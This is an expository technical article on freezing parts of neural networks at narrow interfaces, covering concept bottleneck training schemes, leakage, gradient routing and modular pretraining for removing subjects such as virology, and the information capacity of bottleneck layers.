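# Frozen interfaces between neural networks and what they guarantee about information flow

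## Networks joined at a frozen layer

Training usually adjusts all of a neural network's parameters together to reduce one measure of error. Engineers can also train one network, freeze its parameters, and feed its output to a second network that they train separately. The two often meet at a deliberately narrow layer, sometimes only a few values wide, and everything the second network receives about the input passes through it. Some speech recognisers from the early 2010s use this design, as do image classifiers that list a bird's features before naming its species and systems that attach an image network to an existing language model.

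A narrow, fixed layer may be a good place to inspect such a system, because it holds few numbers and all information passing between the parts must go through it. Whether this inspection is reliable depends on which numbers stay fixed and how the parts were trained.

### A small network cut in two

A neural network might receive six measurements of a bird and pick one of three species. It consists of layers, which are rows of units that compute their values side by side. Each unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and usually passes the sum through a simple curve that keeps it within bounds, for example between 0 and 1. If the layers have 6, 8, 2, 8 and 3 units, the network has 125 adjustable numbers, including the constants.

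Cutting the network at the two-unit layer divides it into a sender and a receiver. The sender has 74 weights and turns the six measurements into two numbers. The receiver has 51 weights and turns those two numbers into three species scores. The two-unit layer is the interface between them, and it is also a bottleneck because it has far fewer units than its neighbours. Each part is a module if it is trained on its own objective. A direct connection from the measurements to the receiver would be a side channel, and the interface would no longer carry everything the receiver gets.

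*A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017), a tutorial for the PyTorch programming library, divides training into two passes. In the forward pass, the network computes an answer from an example. In the backward pass, the software works back from the error to compute each weight's gradient, the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. The software then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Freezing a weight means leaving it out of these updates, so it keeps its value.

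It matters a good deal which side of the interface holds the frozen weights. In an example with one weight per side, the sender multiplies an input of 2 by its weight of 0.5, so the interface value is 1. The receiver multiplies that by its weight of 3 and outputs 3. The right answer is 5, so the squared error is 4. The gradient is −4 for the receiver's weight and −24 for the sender's. With the sender frozen and a step size of 0.01, the receiver's weight moves from 3 to 3.04, while the interface value for this input stays at 1 however long training continues.

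When the receiver is frozen instead, the sender's weight moves from 0.5 to 0.74 and the interface value rises from 1 to 1.48. The gradient still passes through the receiver's fixed weight of 3 on its way back to the sender. In PyTorch, a result requires gradients if at least one of its inputs does.

A frozen sender guarantees that the same input always produces the same interface values, though a retrained receiver may use them differently. A frozen receiver guarantees only that the same interface values always produce the same output; the inputs that produce those values can change. If both are frozen, the whole mapping from input to output is fixed. "Frozen layer" can refer to any of these cases, and a claim about one may not hold for another.

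### Probes and interventions

One of two tools that recur throughout research on interfaces is the probe, a small model trained to recover a chosen property from a network's internal values. For the bird network, one could record the two interface values for a thousand birds and train a classifier to predict from them which birds have spotted wings. A large enough probe could do the recognising itself, so researchers deliberately keep probes simple, usually linear. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that this restriction rules out trivial successes.

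High probe accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the values, but not that the receiver uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, therefore classes probing as correlational evidence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a probe can succeed on values that have no causal connection to the output.

An intervention goes further by overwriting a value inside the network and measuring the effect downstream, which is roughly the definition in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). In the bird network, an experimenter could change one interface value from 0.1 to 0.9, run the receiver again and compare the species scores. If a probe detects spotted wings at the interface, but changing the interface values along the probe's direction never changes the scores, then the information crossed the interface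 and the receiver did not use it.

### Training the two parts

The clearest catalogue of training methods comes from concept bottleneck models, in which each interface unit represents a human-named property, called a concept. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the general form as f(g(x)). The sender g maps the input x to k concept values, and the receiver f maps those values to the final prediction. The prediction therefore depends on x only through the k values. In one of their tasks, x is a knee x-ray, the ten concepts are clinical signs such as bone spurs, and the prediction is a grade of arthritis. In the other, x is a photograph of a bird, the concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes, and the prediction is one of 200 species. To turn an ordinary network into such a model, one only has to resize a layer to k units and add a training objective that ties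 each unit to its concept.

This requires data with two sets of labels, the true concepts c and the true final answer y. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them.

1. **Independent training.** Train g to predict c from x. Separately, and in any order, train f to predict y from the true c. No gradient crosses the interface, because the two modules never meet during training. They meet in use, when f receives g's graded outputs, such as 0.83, in place of the clean 0s and 1s of its training data.
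2. **Sequential training.** Train g to predict c from x, exactly as before, and freeze it. Run the training data through g, and train f to predict y from whatever comes out. The gradient of the final error stops at the interface. The receiver can adapt to the sender's mistakes, for instance by giving little weight to a concept that g often gets wrong, but the sender cannot adapt to the receiver.
3. **Joint training.** Train g and f together to minimise the error on y plus λ times the error on c, where λ is a number that the designer picks. The gradient of the final error now crosses the interface and changes the sender.

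Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, describe sequential training as the compromise. It avoids the mismatch between clean training values and noisy real ones and keeps the final task from reshaping the concepts. Joint training is often the most accurate of the three, but it causes more leakage, which is information that a unit carries beyond the concept it should represent.

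How much joint training distorts the concepts depends on λ. When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network with no concepts, and as λ approaches infinity, the method approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) lowered λ on a synthetic task with coloured shapes. The models stayed nearly perfect at the final task, but their agreement with the true concepts fell to chance. Freezing such a model afterwards would not repair its concepts.

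Duan and Príncipe (2021), in *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation*, call training modular when it needs neither a forward nor a backward pass through the whole system. By this definition, independent and sequential training are modular, but joint training is not. Their basic method is sequential: train the first module on an objective that does not involve the second module's weights, freeze it, and then train the second. The second step needs no forward pass through the whole system because the frozen module always gives the same output for a given input, so an engineer can compute the outputs once, store them, and train the second module on the stored values. Chen, in *Deep and Modular Neural Networks*, similarly distinguishes tightly coupled networks, which train together on one global cost function, from loosely coupled ones, which train separately or in stages.

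These definitions cover gradients and passes but not the labels used to train each module. In most of the methods that Duan and Príncipe survey, the first module is trained to push examples of different final classes apart, so the final task's labels influence the sender even though no gradient from the receiver reaches it. The sender in a sequential concept bottleneck model trains only on concept labels. Both systems are modular, but there is no reason to expect their interfaces to carry the same information.

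### Counting what crosses

The usual measure of that information is mutual information, the average number of bits you learn about one variable from knowing another. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 photographed birds have spotted wings, and that one interface unit gives a hard yes or no, answering "yes" for 450 of the spotted birds and 50 of the plain ones. Without the unit's answer, the uncertainty about whether a bird has spotted wings is exactly 1 bit. The unit is right 90% of the time, so someone who sees its answer still faces a 10% chance of error, which is 0.47 bits of uncertainty by the binary entropy formula. The mutual information between unit and wings is the difference, 0.53 bits. In this example it can range from 0 bits, for a unit that answers at random, to 1 bit, for a unit that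 is always right.

A unit that is correct nine times in ten therefore conveys only about half of the available information. The same calculation works for properties that nobody trained the unit to signal, such as whether the photograph shows the sea. A result above zero for such a property is one way to detect that the unit carries extra information.

### An old design in speech recognition

The practice of joining networks at a frozen layer predates concept bottleneck models. In *Modular Combination of Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling* (2013), Gehring, Lee and colleagues built a speech recogniser from two networks. They traced the idea to 1989 work by Alex Waibel, which reused the hidden units of small networks inside a larger one. Each small network had been trained to tell a few speech sounds apart.

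The sender network took in 330 numbers describing a short stretch of sound. It had five layers of 1,000 units, a bottleneck of 42, one more hidden layer, and an output layer used only for training. It was trained to classify phone states, the short phases into which recognisers divide a speech sound. The researchers then froze its weights and used the 42 bottleneck values as a new description of the sound. They computed these values at several neighbouring moments and trained a second deep network on them to predict a finer set of speech states. This is sequential training, except that the 42 units had no assigned meanings.

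The test material was telephone conversation in Tagalog. The second network got 52.0% of words wrong when it worked from the bottleneck values, compared with 54.7% for the best version working directly from the sound measurements. An older kind of statistical recogniser gained more from bottleneck values, with its error rate falling from 69.7% to 59.6%, so one type of interface worked with two quite different receivers. The comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing, because the combined system is also much deeper than the second network alone. Gehring and colleagues expected that a single deep network could learn a good part of what the sender did, and planned to try joint fine-tuning next. *DNN Acoustic Modeling with Modular Multi-Lingual Feature Extraction Networks*, a follow-up by Gehring, Nguyen and colleagues, applied the design to data from several languages.

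Fewer than 42 units turned out to be enough. In *Analysis of a low-dimensional bottleneck neural network representation of speech* (2015), Bai, Jančovič and colleagues trained networks to classify 49 speech sounds through bottlenecks of 4, 9, 16 and 32 units, then passed the bottleneck values to a separate conventional recogniser. Accuracy rose considerably from 4 units to 9 and only slightly after that. With 9 values per moment of speech, the recogniser identified 70.57% of sounds correctly, compared with 70.95% using the standard description of 39 numbers.

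The training objective mattered more than those last few units. When Bai and colleagues trained the network to reproduce its input, the best result was 56.8%, with 16 bottleneck units. A network with the same layer sizes reached 69.7% when they trained it to classify sounds.

Training did not specify what the units should represent, so it was unclear whether a person could interpret them. Bai, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring how phone classification neural networks learn phonetic information*, plotted the 9-unit values in two dimensions and found vowels, consonants and silence fairly well separated, with a lot of overlap among the finer categories. They then narrowed the bottleneck to 2 units, whose values can be plotted directly. The vowels were arranged much as in phoneticians' vowel charts, with tongue height along one axis and front-to-back position along the other. As a check,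 the team held the weights fixed and used gradients to adjust the two values to maximize the network's confidence in a given sound. Most of the resulting points lay close to the averages for real speech.

The same value on the vertical axis meant different things in different regions of the chart. Among vowels, the axis followed the height of the tongue, but among sounds like /d/ and /t/, it separated voiced sounds from voiceless ones. This limited the interpretation even though there were only two units to interpret and a century of phonetics to compare them with.

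Anyone who plans to rely on a frozen layer, in speech or elsewhere, faces the same uncertainties on a larger scale. They need to know whether the interface stays the same when someone retrains or replaces the modules around it, what information crosses it besides what it was trained to carry, and whether a person can read it well enough to notice when something is wrong.

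## What freezing fixes and what can still change

A frozen sender is guaranteed to produce the same interface values for the same input. It computes z = g(x; θ), where x is the input, θ is all the sender's weights and z is the list of values at the interface. If training never changes θ, the function from x to z stays the same, however long the receiver trains and whatever its objective.

This holds only if θ includes everything that determines the output. Some networks contain normalisation layers that keep running averages of the values passing through them, and these averages can change during training even if every weight is frozen.

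### Changes that freezing does not prevent

The guarantee covers the mapping from inputs to interface values, but the inputs themselves can shift. The unit that was correct for 90% of spotted birds and 90% of plain ones conveyed 0.53 bits about whether a bird had spotted wings when half of the birds did. In a region where only 100 of every 1,000 birds are spotted, the same frozen unit outputs "yes" for 90 of the spotted birds and 90 of the 900 plain ones. Half of its "yes" outputs are now wrong, and the mutual information falls to 0.21 bits, although the mapping is unchanged.

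A trainable layer in front of the sender can also change the sender's inputs. In the one-weight example, the frozen sender multiplied an input of 2 by 0.5 and put 1 on the interface. If a trainable weight placed before the sender starts at 1 and training raises it to 1.2, the sender receives 2.4 and puts 1.2 on the interface for the same original input.

Information can also go round the interface through a side channel. The interface values then remain perfectly reproducible, but the receiver might ignore them.

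Choosing among frozen senders can also restore some of the pressure that freezing removed. Suppose a team trains twenty senders, freezes them, trains a receiver on each and keeps the pair with the best final score. No gradient crosses any interface, but the team still selects a sender whose values suit the receiver. If some senders leak more than others, and the leaked information helps with the final task, the team will tend to pick a leaky one. This is an inference from how selection works, not a measured result. The pressure should be far weaker than a gradient's, because a choice among twenty senders conveys at most 4.3 bits about what suits the receiver, while a gradient adjusts every weight at every step.

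*Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) compares two frozen audio networks as senders by connecting each to the same receiver, a frozen language model, and training only a small connector. Given a recording, the system put the right caption among its top ten 63.1% of the time with the audio network from Qwen2.5-Omni and 46.9% of the time with Dasheng. An outside comparison with simpler receivers had ranked Dasheng above a network from the same family as the Omni network. The Omni network is about seven times larger and had already been trained with a related language model, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of compatibility. But anyone who chose the sender by the receiver's score would have chosen one that earlier training had already fitted to a similar receiver.

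### Frozen weights with moving inputs

In *What Should We Freeze?*, Aguilar (2026) measured how much changing inputs can harm a frozen part of a network. The frozen part is a core, a set of neurons spread through the network that should preserve an old skill while the remaining neurons learn a new one. A core is protected if no path leads into it from any trainable weight, and exposed otherwise. Cutting the incoming connections changes a protected core's computation once, but after that the computation stays fixed for fixed external inputs. The resulting method, which Aguilar calls Guarded Freezing, is to check which paths remain and then choose what to freeze accordingly.

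The cutting technique comes from Mobahi and Bartlett (2026), in *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)*. Their freezing method, DEFT, uses a mask to permanently cut the connections from trainable neurons into frozen ones. It keeps the connections from frozen neurons into trainable ones so that new neurons can reuse old features.

In Aguilar's main test, VGG-8, a small image network that could recognise 20 classes of everyday photographs, learned to read digits. The test covered 20 such transfers and compared three ways of choosing the frozen neurons: DEFT's own rule, random selection and removal-value. Removal-value uses a neuron's capacity c, which is its typical activity multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights. The neuron's score is Nc / (E − c), where N is the number of neurons in the layer and E is their total capacity. In a layer of four neurons with capacities 4, 3,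 2 and 1, the neuron with capacity 4 scores 2.67 and the one with capacity 1 scores 0.44.

With 70% of neurons frozen, the network kept the following accuracy on its old task, where guessing would give 5%:

| How the frozen neurons were chosen | Incoming paths cut | Incoming paths open |
|---|---|---|
| Removal-value | 57.3% | 5.6% |
| DEFT's rule | 52.1% | 5.1% |
| At random | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Accuracy on the new task was about 81% in all six cases. With the paths open, freezing 70% of the neurons preserved almost none of the network's performance on the old task. The random row shows that cutting the paths is not enough either, presumably because the core must be able to do the old task without the neurons it was cut off from. The size of the core matters too. With 40% of the neurons frozen, the best protected core kept only 18.5%, compared with 32.6% when the whole network was trained at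 one-twentieth of the learning rate.

Cutting is much harder in a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Each layer reads a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. A frozen neuron in a late layer therefore receives the sum of all earlier layers' outputs. The connection that carries this sum forward bypasses DEFT's mask.

Aguilar traced the changes in the frozen neurons' inputs to their sources. Attention layers, which move information between words, accounted for about 49%, trainable neurons for 27%, and other frozen neurons for the remaining 24%. These other frozen neurons had fixed weights, but their outputs still changed because their inputs did.

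For this exposed case, Aguilar proposes a different score for each weight, called drift-value. It is the average squared activity of the weight's input, multiplied by the square of how strongly the weight's output affects later values. The method freezes the weights with the highest scores, because updating them would disturb the network most. Aguilar tested the method by teaching 150 invented facts to Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. Aguilar measured the model's old ability by its lowest accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 25%.

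The model started at 57.7%. Training all its weights lowered this to 26.3%, and freezing only the attention layers left it at 35.6%. Also freezing a random 35.2% of the weights in the remaining layers gave 42.6%, while choosing the same number by drift-value gave 50.2%. Choosing them by the empirical Fisher, an older gradient-based score, gave 51.1%, too close to the drift-value result to separate the two. The model learned about 99% of the facts under each of these policies. Aguilar checked that the frozen weights were bit-for-bit identical before and after training, so the losses that remained came from changes elsewhere in the network.

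The image model DINOv3 fared worse under a deliberately harsh training schedule. Its accuracy on photographs was 72.8% before it was trained to recognise three-dimensional point clouds. With a DEFT core, accuracy fell to 4.4% when the core's direct incoming connections were cut and to 3.0% when they were open; the residual path was open in both cases. Freezing attention and the weights with high drift-values left accuracy at 44.0%. Freezing the entire original network and adding new neurons beside it left accuracy at 72.5%, while an adapter of the same size, which also ran on photographs, left it at 37.3%.

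### Adding a module that old inputs never reach

That adapter could do damage because it was active on inputs that did not need it. Tonmoy and colleagues avoid this with a gate. Their base is a frozen model with two billion weights that turns text, images and video into vectors for search. Companies store such vectors in large indexes, and even a slight change to the model would make old and new vectors inconsistent. To add audio, the team attached a small adapter to each of the model's 28 layers:

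- If the input contains audio, the layer's output becomes h + A(h), where h is the frozen layer's output and A is the trained adapter.
- If it does not, the code returns h before any adapter arithmetic begins.

For every input that opens no gate, the extended model provably gives exactly the output of the original. With all gates closed, the computer performs the same operations on the same weights in the same order, so the results are identical. Training the adapters for longer cannot change this, because their weights are not used when the gates are closed. A second proposition covers a base model with several sets of adapters. If exactly one gate is open, the output equals that of a model with only that gate's set.

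Both proofs depend on conditions outside the weights. The original and extended models must use the same numerical precision, software routines and grouping of inputs into batches, because rounding can otherwise differ. Only one gate may be open at a time. When an input contains audio, the extended model's behaviour is new for the whole input, including any accompanying text.

The gate also has to open for the right inputs. The team added thermal images as a second new input type, and a thermal image can be identical in form to an ordinary one when it enters the network. Code can't set that gate by testing the data, so the programmer sets it by choosing which function to call. The guarantee for ordinary photographs therefore depends on callers using the correct function.

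In tests with both adapter sets loaded, outputs for text, images and video were identical to the original model's. The thermal set raised the share of thermal images with the right caption in the top ten from 22% to about 78%. The evidence covers one family of base models and two added input types.

Tonmoy and colleagues distinguish preserving a model's parameters from preserving its computation. LoRA, a fine-tuning method, freezes a weight matrix and adds a small trainable correction to its output. The stored weights don't change, but the correction runs on every input, so the model computes a different function. Other methods set their added parts to zero at the start, which preserves the original outputs only until training changes those parts.

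### Growing a language model on frozen layers

The frozen parts of a network need no gates or cuts to protect them if all the trainable parts sit above them. Bochkov (2025), in *Growing Transformers*, trained language models this way to save memory, since training software stores extra numbers for every weight it updates.

The lowest interface was fixed from the start. The model's vocabulary had 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words), one for each 16-digit binary code. Each token entered the network as the binary form of its number in the vocabulary, repeated to fill 1,024 positions. Language models normally learn these input values, and similar words end up with similar values, but a token's number carries little or no information about its meaning.

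Bochkov trained three layers on top of the code, froze them, trained three more on top of those, and repeated this once to reach nine layers. The output layer, which predicts the next token, kept training throughout. This is sequential training applied twice within one network, with each frozen stack serving as the sender for the next group of layers.

Training in frozen stages worked, but the resulting model had higher perplexity than models trained all at once. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. The staged model reached 4.16, while the same architecture trained all at once on the same binary code reached 3.72. A conventional model with learned input values, also trained all at once, reached 3.77. In these runs, the higher perplexity therefore came from training in frozen stages, not from the crude input code. Staged training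 updated at most 105 million weights at a time, compared with 180.5 million for the model trained all at once on the same code. Each figure comes from a single run, and Bochkov did not tune the methods separately.

Bochkov also says that later training cannot revise early representations, a limit that grows with depth and can make a long-trained model "increasingly rigid". If the first three layers discard a distinction that the ninth would need, no later layer can recover it.

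In a longer run with 16 layers, Bochkov therefore inserted LoRA stages that adjusted all layers a little. The final model scored 28.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, up from 24.6% before the last LoRA stage. That stage also used a much larger share of instruction-following examples, so the gain may have come from the data. The LoRA stages also suspend the guarantee. The original weights stay frozen, but training the LoRA corrections changes the lower layers' outputs and therefore every interface above them.

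### Choosing which weights learn from which data

Ordinary freezing applies to all training data alike. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) makes it depend on the example, so that a given text updates some parts of a network and leaves others alone. During the backward pass, the software multiplies the gradient at chosen points by a mask, where 1 lets the gradient through and 0 stops it. The mask does not change the values the network computes in the forward pass.

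Their simplest demonstration used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Its bottleneck had 32 units. Images of the digits 0 to 4 could train only the top 16 units, and images of 5 to 9 only the bottom 16. A penalty on activity pushed unneeded units toward zero. The researchers then trained a separate decoder on each half as a probe. The decoder for the bottom half rebuilt 5 to 9 well but produced almost the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

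This took some effort because keeping data out of a sender's training does not keep information about such data out of its outputs. In the same work, an ordinary autoencoder trained on only one of these groups of digits could rebuild the other with low error.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a way to separate hazardous knowledge from the rest of a language model. The method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small modules beside the main feed-forward network in each transformer layer, one for each sensitive subject, such as virology. The layer sums the outputs of whichever modules are switched on. Everything else, including the attention layers, forms the core, which is always on.

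Each batch of training text carries a label that determines what runs and what learns:

| Text in the batch | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core and, with probability p, one random module | Everything that runs |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module always; the core with probability q |

Modules for other subjects neither run nor learn on a virology batch. After training, the operator deletes or switches off the modules that a given user should not have. Lowering q isolates virology more strongly, because the core then learns from fewer virology batches. Raising p trains the core to work with modules on or off.

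### Deleting a module and never training on its data

The natural standard for removal is data filtering, which means training a new model without the sensitive text. Roland and colleagues compared removal with filtering using a compute ratio. A ratio of 1 means that a model predicts a kind of text as well as a baseline trained on all the data, and 0.5 means it does only as well as the baseline did halfway through training.

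In their smallest experiment, the team trained models with 26 million weights on two million children's stories covering 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. GRAM scored 0.94 on general stories, 0.95 on topics whose modules were on and 0.77 on topics whose modules were off. Filtered models scored 0.96, 0.96 and 0.78. The team then fine-tuned the models on a small sample of the removed topics, as someone trying to recover them might. The score on those topics rose from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering. For a method that tries to erase knowledge after training, it rose from 0.84 to 0.98, which is almost full recovery.

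A score of 0.77 for a removed topic is high because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict one children's story by training on others. With q set to zero, so that the core never learned from a sensitive batch, removed topics still scored 0.69.

The next experiment trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM's performance was again close to that of filtering on general, retained and removed subjects, and one GRAM run replaced five filtered ones. Switching on all four modules together left performance on virology steady, although training had never used that combination.

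GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. In a test on a model with 400 million weights, the team hid half of the labels. Filtering had to treat unlabelled text as general, so the model learned from some sensitive text and scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, where lower is better. GRAM ran and trained every module on unlabelled text and scored 0.60. Cloud and colleagues had seen a similar effect, which they call absorption. Once a module has learned useful features from labelled text, those features help to predict similar unlabelled text. This leaves less error for the core to correct, so the core learns less of the subject.

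GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. With both methods, performance on the removed subject fell further behind the baseline as the models grew, though there was only one run at each of the two largest sizes. In a blog post about the work, Roland and colleagues add that larger models still predict the removed subjects better in absolute terms, because the baseline improves too. They describe the research as preliminary and say that Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied it to production models. It is also unclear whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

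### Values still flow where gradients are blocked

A gradient mask controls where the network stores what it learns from an example. It does not stop one part of the network from sending values to another while the model runs.

Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 virology-related tokens to a small group of neurons in its first eight layers. When they deleted those neurons, prediction error rose by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on general text. The routing applied only to the virology tokens, and general text had been using the same neurons. Brief fine-tuning on general text reversed most of the increase in general error. After further retraining on two virology documents, the remaining increases were 0.18 for virology and 0.03 for general text.

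GRAM's results at different values of p show the same dependence in both directions. With p at 0, no module ran on general text during training. The small model then scored 0.98 on general stories with every module off, but 0.87 with one on, because that module's output was added to the sum and disturbed the predictions even though the module had not been trained on general stories. With p at 1, a module was always on when the core trained on general stories, and the core came to depend on having one, so the score with all modules off fell to 0.79. Values of p between 0.4 and 0.8 gave about 0.93 both with all modules off and with one on.

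The flow of values also limits what deletion can guarantee. When q is zero, no virology batch updates the core. But if p is above zero, the core sometimes trains on general text while the virology module is running. The module's output affects the error on that text and therefore the core's gradient, so virology data can influence the core indirectly. This follows from the update rules; the experiments do not measure the size of the effect. Deleting the modules would leave exactly the core that general text alone would have produced only if p and q were both zero. But with p at zero, the core never trains on general text while a module is running, and switching one on for a trusted user makes the model worse at everything else.

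## How much a narrow layer can carry

A frozen sender always gives the same interface values for the same input, but this leaves open how much those values reveal about the input. Write X for the input, Z for the interface values and Y for the receiver's output. If Y depends on X only through Z, then

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z),

where I stands for mutual information. This is the data processing inequality. It means that the output can't contain more information about the input than the interface does.

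Because the receiver computes Y from Z alone, I(X;Y) is at most I(X;Z). *Information measures*, a chapter of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, proves this by splitting the information that Z and Y together give about X in two ways. It equals what Z gives plus whatever Y adds once Z is known, which is nothing because Y was computed from Z, so the total is I(X;Z). The total also equals I(X;Y) plus whatever Z adds once Y is known, which can't be negative.

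The same limit applies to any single property of the input. The unit that was right about spotted wings nine times in ten conveyed 0.53 bits about them. A receiver that reads only this unit can't convey more than 0.53 bits about the wings, no matter how large it is or how long it trains. If it makes mistakes of its own, it conveys less. For example, a receiver that flips the unit's answer one time in ten is right 82% of the time and conveys 0.32 bits. General knowledge stored in the receiver's weights, such as how common each species is, can improve its guesses, but it can't supply missing facts about this particular bird.

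All of this requires the interface to be the only route to the receiver. A side channel can break the limit even if it carries no information about the property by itself. In an example adapted from the same notes, half of the birds have spotted wings, and the sender tosses a fair coin for each photograph. It puts 1 on the interface if the coin shows heads and the wings are spotted, or if the coin shows tails and the wings are plain, and 0 otherwise. The interface value and the coin each give 0 bits about the wings on their own, but a receiver that gets the coin result through a side channel can combine the two and always tell whether the wings are spotted. An auditor who measured each route separately would miss this leak.

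### Few units can carry many bits

A hard yes-or-no unit has two states, so d of them have 2^d states and can carry at most d bits. Two such units can't identify one of ten digits, because that takes log2(10), or about 3.3 bits, and they carry at most 2.

Two graded units can carry far more information. Computers often store their values as 16-bit numbers, and the common half-precision format has 15,361 values from 0 to 1. One unit can therefore carry up to 13.9 bits, and two can carry up to 27.8. Two units have about 236 million possible pairs of values, enough in principle to give each photograph in a collection of 200 million its own pair. A receiver that had learned which pair belongs to which photograph could then report anything about any of them.

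Counting units is therefore a poor way to judge how narrow an interface is. The bird model of Koh and colleagues has 112 concept units, and naming one of its 200 species takes 7.6 bits. With hard values (0 or 1), the units could carry up to 112 bits, about 15 times what the task needs. With half-precision values between 0 and 1, they could carry about 1,558 bits.

A layer reaches these ceilings only if it uses all of its states equally often. When hard units compute without randomness, the layer's information about the input equals the entropy of its states, which is the average uncertainty about which state will occur. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a small sample can easily make this entropy look too low. With 1,000 samples, the simplest estimate began to fall below the true value at about 8 units and levelled off near 10 bits, the logarithm of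 the sample size, while the true value kept rising with each added unit. A low estimate may therefore only mean that the sample was too small.

### Why the number of bits depends on precision

Mathematical treatments of networks usually assume real numbers with unlimited decimal places, and one such number could encode a whole library. As a result, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a layer's mutual information with a continuously varying input is infinite if the network has no noise and its activation function is smooth and always rising. With a finite set of inputs, the mutual information in such a network is the same at every layer and throughout training, because two different inputs give exactly the same values only for a vanishingly rare choice of weights. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, it is 12 bits. According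 to *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019), this holds even for a layer with a single unit.

Some earlier studies had nonetheless reported that layers lose information about the input during training. They sorted each unit's values into bins and measured the information in the bin numbers. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with different bin sizes and got different curves, which approached the constant 12 bits as the bins shrank. The earlier studies had actually measured clustering, in which inputs of the same class move closer together at the layer.

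*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) lists binning, added noise and two families of statistical estimators as the usual ways to get a finite number of bits. Each involves a choice by the researcher, so a figure in bits for a graded interface means little without the precision at which the receiver reads the values.

Noise sets that precision explicitly. Suppose that a random error with a bell-curve distribution disturbs each unit's value before the receiver reads it. The most that the unit can carry is

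½ log2(1 + S/N) bits,

where S is the variance of the signal and N is the variance of the noise. If the values have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the noise one of 0.1, the ratio S/N is 9 and the limit is 1.66 bits. With noise of 0.01 the ratio is 900 and the limit is 4.91 bits, so a tenfold cut in noise adds a little over 3 bits.

Two units at the first noise level can carry 3.3 bits, which is the amount needed to identify one of ten digits. Lecture notes by Yao Xie explain the formula geometrically. Noise blurs each message into a small ball, and the capacity depends on how many balls fit into the region that the noisy signals can reach. For these two units the balls are discs, and the ratio of areas is 10. But the discs have soft edges and overlap, so a receiver would sometimes identify the wrong digit from a single reading. At rates close to the limit, errors become negligible only when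 the sender spreads its message over many readings.

If the sender can use arbitrarily large values, the capacity is infinite despite the noise, as another chapter of the MIT OpenCourseWare notes points out. Against noise of 0.1, a sender whose values had a standard deviation of 30 could pass 8.2 bits per unit. A designer who adds noise to restrict an interface must also bound the values.

### Fitting 1,568 tokens into one vector

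A receiver may not be able to use all the capacity that these formulas allow. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text a frozen language model can read from a single input vector. Each such vector normally stands for one token and, in the models tested, consists of some 800 to 4,000 numbers.

The experiment placed one extra vector of random numbers in front of a text. The model then predicted each token of the text from this vector and the tokens before it. The gradient of the prediction error passed back through the frozen model and changed only the vector, for up to 5,000 steps. Each text had its own vector, found by this search rather than produced by a sender network. A text length counted as within capacity if the model, given the correct preceding tokens, predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly.

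Llama-3.1-8B takes vectors of 4,096 numbers as input. At 16 bits per number, each vector holds 65,536 bits. Identifying one of the model's 128,256 tokens takes about 17 bits, so one vector can encode at most roughly 3,860 tokens. The model reproduced 1,568-token passages from old books when given a single vector.

Some of that success comes from the model's own ability to guess English, so Kuratov and colleagues counted how many more tokens the model got right with the vector than without it. For Llama-3.1-8B on book passages, the average gain was 1,094 tokens, or 28% of the ceiling. They also measured information gain, the number of bits by which the vector reduced the model's total uncertainty about the text. They then repeated the test on lists of random words, which a model can hardly guess.

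| Model | Longest book passage (tokens) | Longest random-word list (tokens) | Information gain, books (bits) | Information gain, random words (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 512 | 288 | 1,600 | 2,062 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

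For the Llama models, the gain in bits is about the same for books as for random words, although the number of tokens differs by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. The vector behaves like a fixed budget of bits. It restores a text completely if the model's uncertainty about the text is below the budget, and otherwise reduces that uncertainty by the budgeted amount. Fan fiction published after October 2024 gave the same maximum of 1,568 tokens, so memorised books don't explain the results.

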